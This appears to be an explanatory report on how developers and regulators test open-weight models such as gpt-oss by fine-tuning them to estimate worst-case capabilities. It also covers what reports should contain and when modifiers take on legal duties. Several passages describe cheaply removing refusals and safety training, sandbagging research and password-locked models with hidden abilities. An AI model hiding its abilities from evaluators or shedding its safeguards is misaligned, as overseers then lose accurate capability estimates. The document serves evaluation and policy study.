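| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Done with rewards | Skilled, with a seven-figure computing budget | A near-final checkpoint | The public, in a paper and model card |
| EU Code | Named as one method | Realistic misusers | The model before release, with later updates | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed |

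### How hard the evaluator has to try

METR wants the final score to represent what others could reach with moderate further work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work. The evaluator gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, then studies its failures on a set of practice tasks. METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples include refusals and software bugs that cut off the instructions. Wrong reasoning about a difficult concept is a real failure, because it has no obvious fix. Some failures are trade-offs, where a fix would help on one kind of task and hurt on another. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

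The evaluator tries to correct all of these failures on the practice tasks. On the final test, the evaluator corrects the spurious failures and leaves the real ones. The evaluator can either correct trade-offs or leave them, but has to decide which beforehand.

METR allows evaluators either to fix a spurious failure and rerun the task or to count the run as a success, and the choice can change the score a lot. For example, if a model solves 30 of 100 login repairs, refuses 10 and fails 5 because of a bug, counting the refusals and bug failures as successes gives a score of 45. The model solved 35% of the 85 repairs it properly attempted, so rerunning the other 15 would probably add about five successes and give a score of about 35. The higher score suits evaluators who want to avoid underestimating a model, but it includes about ten repairs that the model would probably have failed.

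METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The gpt-oss model later scored zero on a biology test only because it refused to answer, which supports METR's treatment of refusals.

In its draft guidance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute also tells developers to maximise the model's performance in testing, including by fine-tuning, and is more specific about attackers. Developers should compare their testers' expertise, resources and time with an attacker's. If the testers have less, developers can compensate by giving them more access to the model or an easier task. Developers should also consider leaving a margin of safety for what attackers may learn after release, with a larger margin where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. The draft contains no formula for the margin, so two developers could follow it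 and reach different decisions from the same score.

The AI Security Institute gives better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, scaffolds and groups of cooperating models as examples of ways to bring out a model's abilities. It does not list fine-tuning, though it has fine-tuned models in its own research on sandbagging. An evaluator who used only the listed techniques on an open-weight model would leave out fine-tuning, the main thing that its users can do and a hosted model's users often cannot.

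The EU Code asks for elicitation that matches what realistic misusers could achieve. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so a developer that tested one with prompts alone would struggle to argue that its testing met this standard.

### What the report should contain

METR asks evaluators to read every test run that scored below the maximum and describe why the model failed. A third party can then check the descriptions against the records. METR also lists warning signs. If a model does much better on the practice tasks than on the final ones, the evaluator may have tailored the training too closely to the practice set. If the score falls after the evaluator excludes or reruns faulty attempts, somebody may be manipulating the result.

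Evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. They do not have to rule out every method, because another team that tried 100 strategies might well find one that works. Ideally, another team later tries to improve the score, which makes the declaration much more useful because it becomes a prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

METR's advice to use the highest-scoring version suits a worst-case estimate, but following it does not show the gain over the base checkpoint. The AI Security Institute's practice comes closer to showing that gain because its researchers must establish a suitable baseline and run a pilot study. They also record failed experiments, which helps colleagues see how many methods they tried before one worked. The institute describes this as internal knowledge sharing, so outsiders may not get the same benefit.

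*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes that evaluators register their plans in advance, and notes that no generally established protocol exists. An evaluator who records the test, the training budget and the danger threshold before starting cannot quietly change them after seeing the scores. A sealed registration could have let outsiders confirm later that OpenAI set its unpublished biology thresholds for gpt-oss in advance, though it would not have shown whether they were sensible.

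OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two kinds of report, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews both and recommends to the company's leaders whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Since users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the decision to release it depends more on the capabilities report and on whether its tests included fine-tuning.

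Results also go out of date when a model changes. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute in October 2024, advises testing again after significant changes, such as fine-tuning for a particular field or opening a fine-tuning service. A developer can do this for a model it hosts, but may never learn that somebody has changed weights they downloaded.

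### When a modifier takes on legal duties

The EU AI Act places duties on some people who modify models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the model's developer must evaluate and reduce that risk even if the weights are public. Gomes notes that the European Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

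Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for the computing used to make the change, at one-third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for any other.

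Almost all the fine-tuning in published experiments falls far below this threshold. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours, so one-third would be about 700,000 processor-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. This conversion is rough because the threshold counts operations. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a Qwen model's score on competition mathematics by training it for about seven processor-hours. Even the attacker OpenAI imagined could spend a million dollars fine-tuning gpt-oss and stay under the threshold.

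Training compute is a reasonable guide to how much a model could have learned from scratch, but a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed. Removing refusals, for example, takes very little training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a closed model's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20, and argues that the most dangerous modifications are therefore the ones regulators are least likely to see.

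A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because one low enough to cover a seven-hour run would also cover a hospital that adapts a model to write medical notes and a student who trains one on poetry. A rule based on changes in behaviour would match the risk more closely, but somebody would have to test each modified model.

Other laws can still apply to people below the threshold. Gomes lists product liability for companies that deploy modified models, and civil and criminal liability for foreseeable harm. Other EU rules may apply to the finished product that contains the model. However, liability mostly applies after harm has occurred, and it may not deter someone who already intends to commit a crime. The original developer is therefore the only party the Act can require to consider cheap modifications before the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel,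 2025) reports that the EU Code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. The Code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

### What changed in 2026

Most changes in 2026 affected enforcement and company policy more than testing methods. Under the AI Act as adopted, the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January and requires developers of the largest models to publish information about how they assess severe risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remained the basis for the company's decisions.

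That framework is changing. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity, which is above High. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. A test report that cites the framework should therefore name the version, since the meaning of "High" may change between versions.

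In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government AI institutes, issued best practices for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Such tests are easy to repeat and help evaluators treat different models alike, including a fine-tuned model and its base checkpoint. The evaluator still has to decide how much training to try before running them.

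The American guidance has changed less. NIST took comments on its second draft until March 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final version. The draft cites a 2023 executive order that President Trump rescinded the same month the draft came out.

### Whether a worst-case test should decide a release

Experts agree more on the need for these tests than on what to do with the results. Casper and colleagues, who include researchers from universities, companies and the UK AI Security Institute, consider tests with fine-tuning and other modifications necessary for assessing an open-weight model. They also suggest staged release, in which a developer could first offer a fine-tuning service with few restrictions on the training data, watch how people try to misuse it, and publish the weights later. They examined ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of staged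 release in the documentation, although some developers may have done it without reporting it.

Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations. They write that governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. They stress that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that open release is safe. They also object that one company can release a model with minimal evaluation even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release.

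Their rule is hard to apply strictly, because a fine-tuning test gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities and cannot show that a capable model is safe. How much evidence someone considers enough will depend partly on how much they value open release.

The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research organisations that supports open AI, wants decisions to rest on marginal risk, the additional risk that a model introduces. In its comments on NIST's first draft, it also opposed making developers manage everything others do with their models. NIST's second draft limits its scope to marginal risk. OpenAI's framework contains a similar idea. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase.

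These positions lead to different decisions when a new model shows dangerous capabilities in a worst-case test but an equally dangerous model is already public. A developer that considers only marginal risk could publish the new model, but Özcan and colleagues' rule would forbid this because a rival's earlier release does not mitigate the danger.

Gomes argues that restricting open weights would not affect closed models' fine-tuning services and would create problems of its own. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the processors that advanced AI needs. Elsewhere, a small open-weight model may be the only one an organisation can run and adapt itself. Without it, the organisation would have to send its data to a foreign provider. Gomes also expects restrictions to push some people towards unsupervised sources.

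The evidence for this displacement is indirect and comes mainly from the smuggling of export-controlled chips and from employees who use AI tools their employers have banned. Neither shows what people would do if developers published fewer weights. Gomes would prefer to build chips that can verify what training they run, but the many chips already in use would not have this feature.

Evidence for the benefits of open weights is also limited. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of their economic value and relied on estimates for open-source software and open science. Neither supporters nor opponents of a particular release can therefore convincingly quantify its benefits or harms.

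A worst-case test can justify delaying a model's release if it finds a serious danger that existing models do not already pose, because a release cannot be undone and the developer can still release the model later. A test that finds no such danger deserves less weight, and evaluators should explain what a better-funded attacker might do differently.

### Publishing results without helping attackers

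Other researchers can repeat a test only if they know how the evaluator trained the model, but in hazardous subjects the same information could help an attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says developers should document their methods in enough detail for someone to reproduce them, and publish as much as they can without endangering the public. They may share the most sensitive details only with national security authorities.

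California's Act allows developers to redact what they publish to protect public safety or trade secrets, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives a fuller report than the public does. These arrangements let officials check claims that outside researchers cannot.

Many evaluators publish only an outline of their methods. For gpt-oss, OpenAI disclosed the attacker's assumed budget, the general kinds of training and the scores, but kept the specialist data and the fine-tuned weights private. Readers can judge the design from this but cannot tell whether better data would have raised the scores, which is the main question when a test finds little improvement.

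Withholding weights makes sense for a model trained to be as dangerous as possible, but it is harder to defend for a model with a new safeguard. Qi and colleagues showed that two supposedly durable safeguards were fragile by testing protected models that the original teams had released. If those teams had published only their scores, their claims might have taken much longer to refute.

Developers can also give outside evaluators confidential access, as OpenAI did when METR reviewed its plans for gpt-oss. These reviewers see more than the public does, but the independence of their conclusions depends on the agreement's terms, such as who chooses the reviewers, how long they have, and whether the developer can block publication. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving vetted researchers access to versions with fewer safeguards and promising not to take legal action against those who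 act in good faith. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer such protection, and that some licences discourage safety testing.

METR advises evaluators to test their whole procedure on a reference model whose abilities are well understood, and suggests a password-locked model as a further check. An evaluator could run these checks on ordinary software repairs and publish the data, settings and trained weights. Outsiders could then confirm that the team knows how to bring out a hidden ability, although they would still have to trust that the team's private data was equally good.
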